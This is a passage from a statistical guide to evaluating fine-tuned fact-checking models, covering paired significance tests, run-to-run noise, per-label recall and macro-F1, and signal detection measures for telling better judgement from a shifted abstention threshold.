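The Stuart-Maxwell test covers all three outcomes together, by asking whether the row totals differ from the column totals. Sun and Yang (2008), in *Generalized McNemar's Test for Homogeneity of the Marginal Distributions*, give a formula for three categories that needs no matrix algebra. Let *d*₁, *d*₂ and *d*₃ be each category's row total minus its column total, and let *m*₁₂ be the average of the two cells that connect categories 1 and 2, and so on. Then

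χ² = (*m*₂₃*d*₁² + *m*₁₃*d*₂² + *m*₁₂*d*₃²) / [2(*m*₁₂*m*₂₃ + *m*₁₂*m*₁₃ + *m*₁₃*m*₂₃)]

With correct, wrong and insufficient as categories 1 to 3, the differences are 6, 40 and −46, and the averages are *m*₁₂ = 6.5, *m*₁₃ = 10.5 and *m*₂₃ = 21.5. The statistic is 31,328/867.5 = 36.1 with two degrees of freedom, and p is again far below one in a million. Sun and Yang prefer Bhapkar's variant, χ²/(1 − χ²/*N*), which detects differences somewhat better and gives 41.1 here. The Python library statsmodels calculates both.

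A large statistic doesn't show which categories the items moved between. Stata can split the statistic for a related test, Bowker's test of symmetry, into a contribution from each pair of cells. Each contribution is McNemar's formula applied to that pair. In the example, moves between correct and wrong contribute 0.7, moves between correct and insufficient 3.9, and moves between wrong and insufficient 31.8. Swapping the two models leaves all of these statistics unchanged, so only the table shows whether the change is an improvement.

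### Related claims and repeated training

These tests assume that the claims are independent, but claims in fact-checking sets often aren't. In a second study, *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) grouped 100 claims from FEVER, a collection based on Wikipedia, into 43 families of related claims. A model that gets one claim in a family wrong will probably get the others wrong too. Kotawala compared neighbouring models in the top ten of another leaderboard and found 4 of the 9 gaps too small for a test of that size to detect reliably. Allowing for similarity between questions on the same subject raised the number to 6.

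One solution is a version of McNemar's test for clusters, which *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma* used because each patient and relative had answered several questions. For cluster *k*, with *n*ₖ items, *b*ₖ losses and *c*ₖ gains, let *r*ₖ = (*b*ₖ − *c*ₖ)/*n*ₖ. The statistic is

χ² = (Σ*r*ₖ)² / Σ*r*ₖ²

If every cluster holds one item, this test is the same as the ordinary one. If the 300 claims were 150 pairs of near-duplicates that always changed together, the statistic for correctness would drop from 1.06 to 0.53.

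McNemar's test can't handle accuracy when committed, because the two models commit on different claims. A paired bootstrap can. The evaluator draws whole clusters at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original test, keeping both models' results for every claim. Some clusters will appear twice and others not at all. The evaluator then recalculates the change in every rate, repeats this 10,000 times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. If the claims in the example were independent, the ranges would be roughly as follows:

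| Change after fine-tuning | Estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy over all items | −2.0 points | −5.8 to +1.8 |
| Coverage | −15.3 points | −20 to −10 |
| Accuracy when committed | +11.0 points | +6 to +16 |

So far the range applies to one fine-tuned model. To check whether the training recipe would produce the same shift again, the evaluator in each repetition also draws from the runs trained with different seeds and averages their results on each claim. Three to five runs only roughly show the variation between seeds, which is one more reason to print each run's transition table.

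### When a change is not significant

Abstentions rose in the example, but the p-value of 0.39 doesn't show that accuracy was unchanged. A high p-value can result from a small test as well as from a small difference. *RDF-Based Structured Quality Assessment Representation of Multilingual LLM Evaluations* (2025) reports almost the same p-value for two models whose accuracy differed by 14.3 percentage points, because their results differed on so few questions.

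Kotawala gives a formula for the smallest difference that a paired test of *N* items would detect 80% of the time, at the usual cut-off:

smallest detectable difference = 2.8 × σ/√*N*

Here σ is the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences, counting +1 for a gain, −1 for a loss and 0 for no change. In the example, σ is 0.336, so a test on 300 claims can reliably detect a change of about 5.4 points. Detecting a real change of 2 points would take about 2,200 claims.

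If each model had answered a different set of 300 claims, the standard error of the difference would be 4.0 points instead of 1.9. Evaluators planning a test should therefore use a formula for paired data. Kotawala shows that three of five common formulas and calculators give only half the necessary number of items when a user multiplies the unpaired answer by one minus the correlation between the models.

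To claim that accuracy did not fall by too much, the evaluator has to set a margin, the largest acceptable loss, and show that the real loss is probably smaller. Fine-tuning passes this test, called non-inferiority, if the lower end of the 90% range for the change in accuracy is above minus the margin. Equivalence is a stronger claim that requires the whole 90% range to lie between minus and plus the margin. In the example, the 90% range is −5.2 to +1.2 points, so fine-tuning would pass both tests with a margin of 6 points and fail both with a margin of 5.

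The margin should depend on how the model will be used. Suppose a newsroom runs 1,000 answerable claims a week through its checker, and its staff could handle 30 more that come back without a correct verdict. The margin is then 3 points, and we can't establish from the 300 claims that the fine-tuned model stays within it. If the two models were in fact equally accurate, and disagreed as often as they do here, testing about 780 claims would give an 80% chance of showing that the fine-tuned model stays within the margin. If its true loss were 2 points, about 7,000 claims would be needed for the same chance.

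The margin also has to be fixed before the results are known, because it's always possible to find one that passes afterwards. Felizzi, Causio and colleagues (2026), in *Conviction Without Evidence*, hadn't set a margin. They were open about this and reported the smallest one their data would support. They tested whether a model abandons a diagnosis more readily under pressure when a blank picture replaces the medical image. In their test with invented expert opinions, the difference was 3.7 points, but the data could only rule out differences above 10.5 points.

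### Running the same model twice

Significance tests account for chance in which claims were chosen for the test, but they don't measure how many claims would have changed labels if the evaluator had rerun the original model. That number is the noise floor, and it is often well above zero even at temperature zero, where a model should always choose its most likely next word.

Felizzi and colleagues incidentally measured how often a model's answers change between identical runs. They ran two experiments on the same 60 questions from the Italian medical licensing exam, and the first turn of both used the same model, prompt, image and settings. The answers agreed on 57 of the 60 questions. With blank images they agreed on 55, and in three of the five disagreements the model abstained in one run and answered in the other. Sixty questions are too few for a precise figure, because three changes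 in 60 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 1% to 14%.

Pavlíček and colleagues measured how verdicts change between identical runs on a larger set. They sent a 9-billion-parameter model the same requests for 293 claims in two runs, and it returned a different verdict on 20 of them. Eleven of these changes affected whether the verdict was correct, but they nearly cancelled out, so the number of correct verdicts changed by one on each of the three datasets. In another pair of runs, with evidence retrieved from much larger collections, 32 verdicts changed and accuracy changed by +4.0, −5.4 and +2.0 points.

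Evaluators should spread repeat runs over different sessions and alternate between the two models, because consecutive runs can hide noise. In that second setting, two consecutive runs gave identical replies on all 293 claims, yet both differed from an earlier run on 32 verdicts. An evaluator who compared only those two runs would have concluded that there was no noise. Pavlíček and colleagues suspect that the server's reuse of stored computations played a part, but they didn't isolate the cause.

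A repeat run is best presented as a transition table of the original model against itself. At the rate of 20 in 293, about 20 of the 300 claims in the worked example would change label without any training, compared with the 77 that changed after fine-tuning. Noise also tends to move claims in both directions, so it can't plausibly explain why 55 claims moved into "insufficient evidence" and only 9 moved out. It could explain the net loss of 6 correct verdicts, because Pavlíček and colleagues saw changes of up to five claims in about a hundred between runs of one model.

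Noise also distorts individual cells. Some of the original model's 180 correct verdicts were correct by chance, and a second run of the same model would get a few of them wrong. Some of the verdicts counted as lost through fine-tuning were therefore never reliable. Running the original model five times and building the "correct" row from claims it gets right at least four times measures the loss from fine-tuning more accurately.

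### Counting conversions by their effect

In the same study, Pavlíček and colleagues audited abstentions that came from fixed rules rather than from training. In their fact-checker, a language model gives a verdict, and the rules then check it and change it to "not enough information" if it fails. One claim stated that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The model's reasoning correctly concluded that the claim was refuted, but its verdict field contained "supported". A rule found no supporting passage for that verdict and replaced it with an abstention.

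They call each replacement a conversion. A conversion is harmful if it removes a correct verdict, beneficial if it turns a wrong verdict into a correct "not enough information", and neutral if the verdict is wrong before and after. The same count works for fine-tuning, with the original model's verdict as the starting point.

| Conversions to "not enough information" or "insufficient evidence" | Harmful | Beneficial | Neutral |
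|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, main test of 293 claims | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Rules, the 100 AVeriTeC claims among them | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Rules, ten models judging the same evidence | 57 | 22 | 35 |
| Worked example, 300 answerable claims | 15 | 0 | 40 |

Beneficial conversions can only happen on unanswerable claims, so the worked example has none. Its 40 neutral conversions are the avoided errors. Calling them neutral makes sense if only correct verdicts count, but a user who prefers no verdict to a wrong one would call them an improvement. It is safer to report them as "wrong to insufficient" and decide separately how to value them.

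In the main test, the excess of harmful conversions over beneficial ones (10 to 5) could be due to chance (exact p = 0.30). The loss on AVeriTeC is more persuasive because it recurred in every version of the system tested, although those versions judged the same claims and often used the same evidence. The effect also depended on the model. For one of the ten models, the rules removed a net 15 correct verdicts, largely because the model often reported that the evidence covered too little of the claim. Fine-tuning could change how a model fills in the fields that the rules use, and the rules would then shift the final verdicts even if the model's own verdicts stayed the same. If a checker has such rules, the evaluator should save the verdicts before and after the rules apply and build a transition table for each set.

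### The known/unknown table

Research on abstention tuning often uses a smaller table. An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, call a question known if the initial model answered it correctly and unknown if it answered wrongly. They then count what the tuned model does with each kind. These are their cells, filled with the worked example:

| Initial model | Tuned model correct | Tuned model wrong | Tuned model abstains |
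|---|---|---|---|
| Known (180) | *N*₁ = 160 | *N*₂ = 5 | *N*₃ = 15 |
| Unknown (90) | no cell | *N*₄ = 42 | *N*₅ = 40 |

They calculate one score for answering what the model knows and another for abstaining on what it doesn't:

F1 for answering = 2*N*₁ / (2*N*₁ + 2*N*₂ + *N*₃ + *N*₄)

F1 for abstaining = 2*N*₅ / (*N*₃ + *N*₄ + 2*N*₅)

In the example, these scores are 0.83 and 0.58. An and Xu measure overall reliability with the harmonic mean of the two scores, which stays low if either score is low. Here it is 0.68.

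The table has no cell for the 8 errors that the tuned model corrected and no row for the 30 claims that the original model left open, so it leaves out 38 of the 300 claims. This omission matters most when tuning teaches the model something. An and Xu's method, which also rewards correct answers, raised a Llama model's accuracy from 48.8% to 59.4% on questions of the kind it was trained on, so at least a tenth of those questions must have changed from wrong to correct. They report accuracy separately, so the improvement is visible, but the reliability score doesn't count it.

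The scores are also hard to interpret without the random baseline. Withholding 55 verdicts at random in the worked example would give a reliability score of about 0.38, so 0.68 is a clear improvement. Some published scores are below the random baseline. On SciQ, a set of science exam questions, An and Xu's initial Llama model was right 65.3% of the time. Withholding each of its answers on a coin toss would score about 47.5 out of 100. R-Tuning, an earlier method that trains a model to abstain on questions it got wrong, scored 39.5, while An and Xu's method scored 62.3.

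## Checking that every label still works

The transition table covered only the 300 answerable claims. Adding the 100 unanswerable ones lets the evaluator examine each label separately. This is necessary because a model's overall score can improve even when the model has almost stopped using one of the labels.

### Recall, precision and macro-F1

A label's recall is the share of items truly belonging to that label that the model labels correctly. Its precision is the share of items given that label that truly belong to it. In the worked example, recall and precision for "insufficient evidence" move in opposite directions.

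| All 400 claims | Original model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 55.0% | 59.5% |
| "Insufficient evidence" verdicts | 70 | 140 |
| of these, on unanswerable claims | 40 | 64 |
| Recall of "insufficient evidence" | 40% | 64% |
| Precision of "insufficient evidence" | 57% | 46% |
| Correct verdicts on answerable claims | 180 | 174 |

The fine-tuned model returns "insufficient evidence" twice as often as the original, and only 24 of the 70 extra verdicts are right. That is better than chance, since changing 70 of the original model's 330 definite verdicts to "insufficient evidence" at random would have been right about 13 times. But a user who sees "insufficient evidence" now has less reason to believe it, because more than half of the fine-tuned model's "insufficient evidence" verdicts are wrong.

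These counts also don't show whether the verdicts the model lost were "supported" or "refuted". Suppose the original model judged 90 supported and 90 refuted claims correctly. In the most lopsided case, all 20 lost verdicts were on refuted claims and all 14 new ones were on supported claims. Recall of "refuted" would then fall from 60% to 47%, while recall of "supported" would rise from 60% to 69%. The total correct would still be 174, but the model would be much worse at catching false claims, which may be the main reason for using it.

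To combine precision and recall for one label, evaluators use F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 averages the labels' F1 scores, counting each label equally, so a model that relies on one verdict scores low. Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar (2026), in *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs*, tested claim checkers on 2,035 scientific claims, of which 50.4% lacked sufficient evidence. A model that always answered "not enough evidence" would be right 50.4% of the time but score only 0.22 on macro-F1, because that label's F1 would be 0.67 and the other two would score zero. Accuracy is even less informative when few claims lack evidence. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025), a study of political claims, models looked accurate at flagging missing information because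 most claims had enough information, but their precision and recall on the claims that lacked it were low.

Macro-F1 doesn't replace the separate figures, though. In the worked example, it rises from 0.54 to 0.59 if supported and refuted claims behave alike, so, like accuracy, it doesn't reveal the lower precision of "insufficient evidence". Precision also depends on the mix of items in the test, so macro-F1 does too, as *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) explains.

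A report should also state how it calculated macro-F1. *Macro F1 and Macro F1* (Opitz and Burst, 2019) found two formulas with that name. The first averages the labels' F1 scores, and the second averages precision and recall across labels before combining them. The results can differ by as much as 0.5. In the test by Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues, a small language-inference model scored 0.32 by the first formula and would have scored 0.50 by the second with the same verdicts. The first is safer here because it doesn't let high recall on one label make up for low precision on another. If a model never uses a label, the label's precision is zero divided by zero. The Python function *precision_recall_fscore_support* in scikit-learn, which calculates these figures, has a setting for that case. Counting the label's F1 as zero keeps the failure visible.

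### A cautious rule that made verdicts worse

Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues tested a cautious rule that they expected to help. They paired each of three language models with the language-inference model, kept a definite verdict only when both agreed, and otherwise returned "not enough evidence". With Qwen3 8B, the best of the three, the rule lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 74.8% because it corrected 11 verdicts but overrode 133 that had been right.

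Average precision across the three labels barely changed, from 82.1% to 82.3%. But precision for "not enough evidence" fell from 76% to 68%, and recall for "supported" fell from 63% to 49%. A small rise in precision for "contradicted" offset the loss in the average. Part of the decline comes from how the test was built. All the claims lacking evidence came from one dataset, and all the contradicted claims came from another, in which every claim had a definite verdict. Every switch to "not enough evidence" in that second dataset was therefore an error, and accuracy there fell by 17 to 19 points.

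### High scores from a model that stopped deciding claims

Feng's study shows how far this can go with fine-tuning while the headline figures improve. Feng trained a small model, with 64 million parameters, on larger models' responses (a technique called distillation). The model had to judge claims about restaurants from reviews, and to answer recommendation queries or abstain when the reviews weren't sufficient.

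Each of the 4,330 training items had three responses from the larger models. A separate filter, fitted on human-labelled examples, estimated how likely each response was to contain the right decision. Feng's main version discarded low-scoring responses and weighted the rest in proportion to their scores. Seven other versions used different training material but the same small model and number of training steps. Feng ran all eight with three seeds and tested them on 167 claims and 100 queries.

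| Training material | Accuracy | Macro-F1 (five labels) | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset labels only | 58.8% | 0.586 | 43.4% |
| Larger models' answers, no explanations | 35.3% | 0.308 | 98.3% |
| One larger model's explanations | 38.0% | 0.340 | 93.8% |
| Three models' responses, unfiltered | 46.8% | 0.345 | 63.2% |
| Filtered | 66.0% | 0.530 | 13.5% |
| Filtered and weighted | 63.4% | 0.477 | 13.5% |
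| Filtered, with a different weighting | 63.7% | 0.489 | 13.9% |
| Filtered and weighted, using each model's role | 63.4% | 0.480 | 13.7% |
| No model: always "not enough info" or "abstain" (calculated) | 58.4% | 0.300 | 0% |

An unsafe action is a definite verdict on a claim that the evidence leaves open, or an answer to a query that called for abstention. Confusing "supported" with "refuted" doesn't count. Never giving a definite verdict or answer, as in the last row, therefore avoids every unsafe action, and its accuracy is still almost 12 points higher than the unfiltered version's.

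Filtering and weighting raised accuracy by 16.6 points over unfiltered distillation. Feng resampled the seeds and groups of related test items and found a 95% range of 6.7 to 24.6 points. They also cut unsafe actions by almost four fifths and raised macro-F1 by 0.13. The results look very different when recall is measured separately for each label.

| Correct label | Test items | Recall, unfiltered | Recall, filtered and weighted |
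|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 44 | 78.8% | 3.0% |
| Refuted | 34 | 0% | 0% |
| Not enough info | 89 | 64.4% | 95.5% |
| Answer | 33 | 100% | 100% |
| Abstain | 67 | 0% | 74.6% |

Neither version identified any refuted claims, and the weighted version also stopped identifying nearly all the supported ones. Multiplying recall by the number of items gives about 86 correct judgments on the 167 claims for the weighted version (52%), down from 92 for the unfiltered version (55%). Labelling every claim "not enough info" would get 89 right (53%), and two of the three runs did this. The whole gain in accuracy came from the queries, where correct decisions rose from 33 to 83 out of 100.

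The problem didn't show up in macro-F1 because the score averaged the two tasks together. The F1 of "abstain" rose from zero to about 0.85, which added 0.17 to the five-label average and outweighed the loss on claims. An evaluator should calculate macro-F1 separately for each task and check that every label has some recall in every run. Feng had made the recall check a condition for claiming success, and the weighted version failed it.

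The zero recall depends partly on a fixed threshold. The software returned "supported" or "refuted" only if the model gave that verdict a probability of at least 0.55 and a lead of at least 0.10 over "not enough info". In the two runs without definite verdicts, the highest probabilities were 0.542 and 0.545. A slightly lower threshold might have produced some definite verdicts, but Feng didn't change it after seeing the test results. The results therefore show that the checker couldn't decide claims as configured, but the model may still have had information about which claims were true.

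Feng also checked whether the filtered training made the model's written answers more faithful to the evidence. Two people examined 20 definite outputs from each version, all from one seed, without knowing which version had produced them. The evidence supported 1 of the 20 outputs from the unfiltered version and none of the 20 from the weighted one, compared with 7 of 20 from the version trained only on dataset labels. Feng calls the audit inconclusive because the outputs weren't matched across versions. The mismatch is probably worse than that suggests, because the weighted version gave no definite verdicts on claims in the audited run. All 20 of its outputs must therefore have been answers to queries, while the unfiltered sample could include both answers and verdicts.

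The study is a single-author preprint that tested one very small model on one subject with three seeds, and only 353 of its training items had human-checked labels. A larger model may not collapse in this way, but a model of any size tested on such a mix of claims and queries could gain 16 points of accuracy while getting worse at judging claims.

### When more non-committal verdicts are an improvement

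A model can also give many more non-committal verdicts and still improve on every label. Nayakanti, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Verdicts Without Annotated Evidence*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B to decide whether a contract supports a statement, contradicts it or doesn't mention it. The training labels were the correct verdicts, with no explanations or marked passages. The test covered 17 statements about each of 123 contracts, or 2,091 decisions.

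| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 74.7% | 89.6% |
| Recall of "entailment" (supported) | 88.9% | 91.1% |
| Recall of "contradiction" | 76.4% | 83.2% |
| Recall of "not mentioned" | 59% | 89.5% |
| Share of verdicts that were "not mentioned" | 27.4% | 42.5% |

After training, the model returned "not mentioned" far more often. It had been underusing the label, which was correct for 43.2% of the items. Training fixed 359 verdicts and broke 48. The precision of "not mentioned", calculated from the published counts, fell only from 93% to 91%. The model also gained about 36 correct definite verdicts, which a stricter threshold alone wouldn't explain.

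Nayakanti and colleagues tested a second method that comes closer to such a trade. The model and a larger one wrote explanations that quoted the contract. Software kept the explanations that reached the recorded verdict, and the model trained on those. It gained 113 correct "not mentioned" verdicts and lost 9 correct definite ones. The value of a rise in non-committal verdicts depends largely on how many of the extra ones are correct, and the cases so far differ greatly. The figures below are net changes, some calculated from rounded percentages.

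| Change | Extra non-committal verdicts | Of these, right | Correct definite verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 70 | 24 (34%) | −6 |
| Agreement rule with Qwen3 8B (Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues) | 161 | 11 (7%) | −133 |
| Training on selected explanations (Nayakanti and colleagues) | 142 | 113 (80%) | −9 |
| Training on verdicts alone (Nayakanti and colleagues) | 316 | 275 (87%) | +36 |

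Nayakanti and colleagues also relabelled the untrained model's verdicts according to the errors it usually made on the training data, without reading the contracts. Recall of "not mentioned" rose from 61% to 69%, but precision fell from 93% to 83%. After training on verdicts, recall rose by 30 points and precision hardly changed, so using a label at closer to its true frequency doesn't produce the same pattern.

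Some of the improvement may come from something other than better reading. The same 17 statements appear in training and test, and a method that used only the statement, not the contract, scored 65.9%. The fine-tuned model scored much higher, but it may have learned which verdicts are common for each statement as well as how to read contracts. The dataset has been public since 2021, so it could also have been in the model's earlier training data. Unreadable replies, which counted as wrong, fell from 25 to none, which accounts for at most 25 of the net 311 corrections. Nayakanti and colleagues also trained with only one seed, which is a real weakness given how much Feng's results differed between seeds.

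### Correct verdicts with poor evidence

Per-label recall measures verdicts, but a claim checker may also have to quote the passages that support them. Nayakanti and colleagues used F1 to measure how closely the models' quotations overlapped with passages that human annotators had marked. They also counted how often every quotation in a reply appeared word for word in the contract.

| Model | Verdict accuracy | Passage F1 | All quotations verbatim |
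|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 74.7% | 0.493 | 59.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 78.6% | 0.625 | 77.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.8% | 0.493 | 48.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained on verdicts | 89.6% | 0.564 | 72.9% |

The fine-tuned model was much more accurate than Gemma but worse at finding the relevant passages. It found only 41.5% of the passages the annotators had marked. GPT-5.2 reached more correct verdicts than the untrained Qwen model but was no better at finding the passages.

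Training on verdicts improved the quotations somewhat, although the model saw none in training. Nayakanti and colleagues suggest this is because the model quotes nothing when it wrongly says "not mentioned", so correcting the verdict lets it quote passages it could already find. But such training doesn't penalise a right verdict that rests on the wrong passage. When they asked this model only for a verdict, it was 89.9% accurate and gave no evidence. If people will rely on the quotations, the evaluator has to check them separately.

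### Labels a model uses too little

Low recall of a non-committal label is the opposite failure. In *Veri-R1* (2025), the larger versions of two model families had lower recall of "not enough info" than the smaller ones, and one 7-billion-parameter model labelled many "not enough info" claims "refuted". In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) studied this failure using two non-committal labels: "insufficient" for evidence that doesn't settle the claim and "conflicting" for evidence that points both ways. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia. The evidence refuted it for healthy people but qualified this for patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. The benchmark's label was "conflicting", but a panel of three models returned "refuted" with an average confidence of 0.96.

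Xu then tested four newer models on claims from AVeriTeC and gave them the evidence its annotators had collected, so a failed search couldn't explain the errors. The table shows how often each model gave a definite verdict when the benchmark's label was non-committal.

| Model | 150 conflicting claims | Conflicting claims, neutral prompt | 35 insufficient claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% | 63.3% | 8.6% |
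| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.0% | 64.4% | 20.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.0% | 63.1% | 28.6% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.3% | 59.3% | 20.0% |

The main prompt strongly encouraged "conflicting", listing situations that called for it and giving three worked examples. When Xu reduced the instructions to the four labels and a short definition of each, all four models gave more definite verdicts. The paper is inconsistent about whether the main prompt also caused more false "conflicting" labels on one-sided evidence, so the prompt's net benefit is unclear. On a second dataset, where Xu created conflicts by combining opposing passages, three of the four models overcommitted more often on insufficient claims than on conflicting ones, so the problem isn't limited to mixed evidence.

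Failure to notice the conflict explains only some of these errors. Xu asked the models, in a fresh conversation, whether the evidence contained material on both sides. GPT-5.6 Terra said yes and quoted both sides for 29 of the 44 claims with conflicting evidence on which it had given a definite verdict. Claude Sonnet 5 did the same for 28 of 45. The other two models failed a validity check that Xu had set in advance, so their answers are inconclusive. The first two models' answers show that they could recognise the conflict when asked, but not that they had recognised it when giving their verdicts.

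Making the models list the evidence on each side before deciding helped three of the four, though the side effects differed. GPT-5.6 Terra gave 17 fewer definite verdicts on conflicting claims, but it wrongly labelled 11 more of the 100 one-sided claims "conflicting". gpt-oss-120b gave 14 fewer definite verdicts on conflicting claims and mislabelled no more of the one-sided claims than before. To an evaluator who measured only recall of "conflicting", GPT-5.6 Terra would have seemed to improve at least as much as gpt-oss-120b.

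Recall also depends on how reliable the benchmark's labels are. Xu and a colleague tried to check them but stopped after a trial with 20 claims. One reviewer judged three of the claims to be truly conflicting, the other judged two, and no claim was on both lists. Some of the errors in the table may therefore be defensible verdicts on badly labelled claims. Before an evaluator attributes a change in a rare label's recall to fine-tuning, at least two people should independently label a sample of the items with that label.

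## Separating better judgement from a changed threshold

In the worked example, "insufficient evidence" became more common on both unanswerable and answerable claims. This could mean better judgement, a changed threshold or both. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study judgements made from uncertain evidence, provides separate measures of the two.

### Sensitivity and threshold

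The theory assumes that a model makes an overall estimate of how incomplete the evidence for each claim is, which we can picture as a score. Unanswerable claims score higher on average than answerable ones, but the two groups overlap. The model returns "insufficient evidence" when the score is above a threshold.

Sensitivity, written d' ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two groups' average scores, in units of their spread. A model with a d' of zero can't tell the groups apart. The threshold, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the two averages. With a lower c, the model answers "insufficient evidence" at smaller gaps in the evidence, so it needs more evidence to give any other verdict.

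Two rates are enough to estimate both. The hit rate, H, is the share of unanswerable claims that get "insufficient evidence", and the false-alarm rate, FA, is the share of answerable claims that get it. Then

d' = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −(z(H) + z(FA)) / 2

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Most spreadsheets calculate it with the function NORM.S.INV.

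| | Original model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| H | 40/100 = 0.40 | 64/100 = 0.64 |
| FA | 30/300 = 0.10 | 76/300 = 0.253 |
| z(H) | −0.25 | 0.36 |
| z(FA) | −1.28 | −0.66 |
| d' | 1.03 | 1.02 |
| c | 0.77 | 0.15 |

Sensitivity hardly changes, while the threshold falls by about 0.6. If the original model kept its d' of 1.03 but had a threshold low enough to abstain on 25.3% of the answerable claims, its z(H) would be 1.03 − 0.66, or about 0.36. It would then abstain on 64 of the 100 unanswerable claims. A lower threshold alone would therefore produce all 24 of the extra correct verdicts.

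The sign of c depends on which verdict the evaluator treats as the response. Here a falling c means more abstention, but a study that treats acting or answering as the response would report the same change as a rising c.

The formulas also fail when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. This would happen with a model that labels every claim "not enough info". A common correction adds 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total before calculating the rates.

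With only 100 unanswerable claims, the change in d' is uncertain by roughly ±0.3 to ±0.4 (95% range), depending on how much the two models' abstentions on those claims overlap. The fall in c is much larger than its margin of about ±0.2. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), which applies the theory to judging building damage from images, calls a change a threshold shift if c moves by more than 0.10 and d' doesn't. The worked example meets this rule on its point estimates, but narrowing the range for d' to ±0.10 would require about 9 to 17 times as many claims. *FearCaut-Qwen* also warns that a looser threshold can raise accuracy and macro-F1 when a test contains many cases of the favoured category, even if discrimination stays the same or gets worse.

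Real models show threshold shifts too. On the agent tasks described earlier, Liu and colleagues found that d' was almost the same for two successive generations of DeepSeek models, at 1.27 and 1.32. The threshold for abstaining rose from 0.49 to 0.76, with a 95% range of 0.14 to 0.41 for the increase, so the later generation was more inclined to act. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applies the same formulas to refusals, counting a refused unsafe request as a hit and a refused safe one as a false alarm. It reports that system prompts shift the threshold for refusing more than they change how well models tell unsafe requests from safe ones.

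Training can also raise or lower sensitivity. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared six base models with their post-trained versions. When the models judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text, post-training lowered d' by 0.34 on average. Some models' answers ordered the texts in reverse, giving a d' below zero, which no change of threshold could cause. On true and false statements containing negations, post-training improved poor answers from several base models. Simple classifiers could already recover the truth of those statements from the base models' internal states, so a higher d' doesn't have to mean new knowledge.

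### When the assumptions fail

The formulas assume that the scores of both groups form bell curves with the same spread. If they don't, moving the threshold changes d' even though the model is no better or worse at telling the groups apart.

Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested the equal-spread assumption on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each model answered 8,000 general-knowledge questions at seven temperatures, giving 168,000 answers in total. Cacioli used the average log-probability of an answer's tokens as the evidence score and measured how well it separated correct answers from wrong ones. If the spreads are equal, a plot of z(H) against z(FA) at many thresholds is a line with a slope of 1. The slope was below 1 in all 42 combinations of model, question set and temperature. At a temperature of 1, it ranged from 0.54 to 0.63 for the two instruction-tuned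 models and was 0.78 and 0.84 for the base model on the two question sets.

Those slopes describe right and wrong answers, so an evaluator can't simply apply them to answerable and unanswerable claims. But a similar slope would change the reading of the worked example. With a slope of 0.6, lowering the original model's threshold to match the fine-tuned model's false alarms would raise its correct abstentions from 40 to only about 55. The other 9 would then suggest better judgement. For unequal spread, the usual replacement for d' is

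d_a = √(2 / (1 + *s*²)) × [z(H) − *s* × z(FA)]

where *s* is the slope. (Cacioli's text attaches *s* to z(H) instead, which doesn't fit its own definition of *s*.) With *s* = 0.6, d_a rises from 0.63 to 0.92, so the same counts that looked like a pure threshold shift now look like a shift plus an improvement.

One pair of rates isn't enough to estimate the slope. If the software reports the probability of the "insufficient evidence" label, the evaluator can apply many cut-offs to it and plot the results. The area under the curve (AUC) of H against FA is simpler to report and needs no assumption about spread. It is the chance that a randomly chosen unanswerable claim gets a higher probability of "insufficient evidence" than a randomly chosen answerable one, so 0.5 means no discrimination. If fine-tuning has changed only the threshold, the AUC should stay about the same.

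This comparison works because the answerable and unanswerable claims are the same for both models. An AUC for separating a model's right answers from its wrong ones is harder to compare, because each model produces different answers. In Cacioli's study, that AUC rose by 0.07 to 0.15 between the lowest and highest temperatures, even though accuracy fell. The base model's accuracy on TriviaQA, for example, dropped from 59.2% to 33.6%.

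The choice of measure also affects Cacioli's conclusion that instruction tuning mainly moves the threshold. At a temperature of 1, d_a was 1.45 for the base version of Llama 3 and 1.39 for the tuned version, while c differed by 0.48. But AUC fell from 0.84 in the base version to 0.77 in the tuned version, a difference well outside the margins of error. At a temperature of 0.1, d_a was higher for the tuned version. The comparison is weak evidence about tuning in general, because it was exploratory and a manual check found that the scoring software missed 30.1% of matches.

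### Comparing answers at equal coverage

So far, sensitivity has meant distinguishing claims that the evidence settles from claims it leaves open. A claim checker also has to choose correctly between "supported" and "refuted". On the answerable claims, accuracy when committed rose from 66.7% to 77.7%. The evaluator needs to know whether the original model could have matched that by withholding its least confident verdicts.

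1. For each of the 270 answerable claims on which the original model commits, record its confidence, such as the probability it gives to its chosen label.
2. Sort the claims from most to least confident.
3. Keep the top 224, because the fine-tuned model also commits on 224, and change the other 46 to "insufficient evidence".
4. Count the correct verdicts among the 224 and compare them with the fine-tuned model's 174.

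Suppose the original model with a cut-off would have 173 correct verdicts, 51 errors and 76 abstentions. The fine-tuned model has 174, 50 and 76. For these claims, adding the cut-off, which takes one line of code, would have given nearly the same results as fine-tuning.

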